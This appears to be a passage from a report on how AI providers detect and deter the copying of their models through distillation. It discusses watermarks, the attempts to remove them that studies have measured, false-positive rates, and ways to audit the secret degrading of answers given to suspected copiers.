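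A student model can pick up the watermark's pattern from its training data. Diao and colleagues cite research showing that the pattern can be detected even if only a small part of the data was watermarked. The pattern could give outsiders better evidence than a provider's private account records, particularly if an independent body held the key. It would still not prove who collected the answers, since the student's developer might have found them on the web.

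Copiers can try to remove a watermark from a model's answers before training a student model on them. Liu and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing watermarked answers or translating them from English into French and back. They found that weakening the watermark could also make the student less capable and less like the original, so a copier may have to choose between leaving evidence and getting a worse copy.

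Most watermarks slightly change the model's choice of words, so they affect honest users a little. But the change is the same for everyone, and a false alarm leads to an investigation of another company's model rather than worse answers for a customer.

### How a provider could show that it spares honest customers

Providers reply that well-aimed countermeasures don't have to harm legitimate customers. The Frontier Model Forum says it wants to raise awareness of copying without discouraging legitimate uses, including authorised distillation. Anthropic's reported false-positive rate of under 0.1% is the most specific evidence for this view. The company presumably also wants to avoid losing revenue from honest customers. According to 许, it says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens' worth of copiers' traffic.

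That incentive is weaker for secret alteration, because a customer who doesn't know about it may keep paying. The 0.1% figure is for a classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, so it doesn't show how often a system that decides whose answers to degrade would make mistakes. Mistakes could also fall mainly on a few customers, such as certain law firms or research groups, and a rate per request wouldn't show this.

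A provider could publish how many accounts it has acted against and how many of those proved to belong to honest users, with separate figures for businesses, researchers and individuals. It would need to explain how it decides that a user is honest, since customers who don't know they are getting altered answers can't appeal. An auditor could check a random sample of flagged accounts.

The provider should also measure how much a false alarm harms a customer. It could apply the alterations to some of the answers given to customers who had agreed to take part, without telling them which, and compare how often the altered and normal answers were correct. This would measure Jiang's DC on real work. If the difference was close to zero even on difficult questions, a false alarm would do little harm, but the provider would then have to show that the same alterations still hurt a copier who filters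 the answers.

Outside evaluators could test the whole system by opening ordinary accounts without identifying themselves. Some accounts could behave like a busy engineering team and others like a research group running a benchmark. The evaluators could then compare the answers these accounts received with answers from accounts where the provider had promised not to alter the output. The provider would have to agree in advance not to treat the test as an attack, without knowing which ordinary accounts were part of it.
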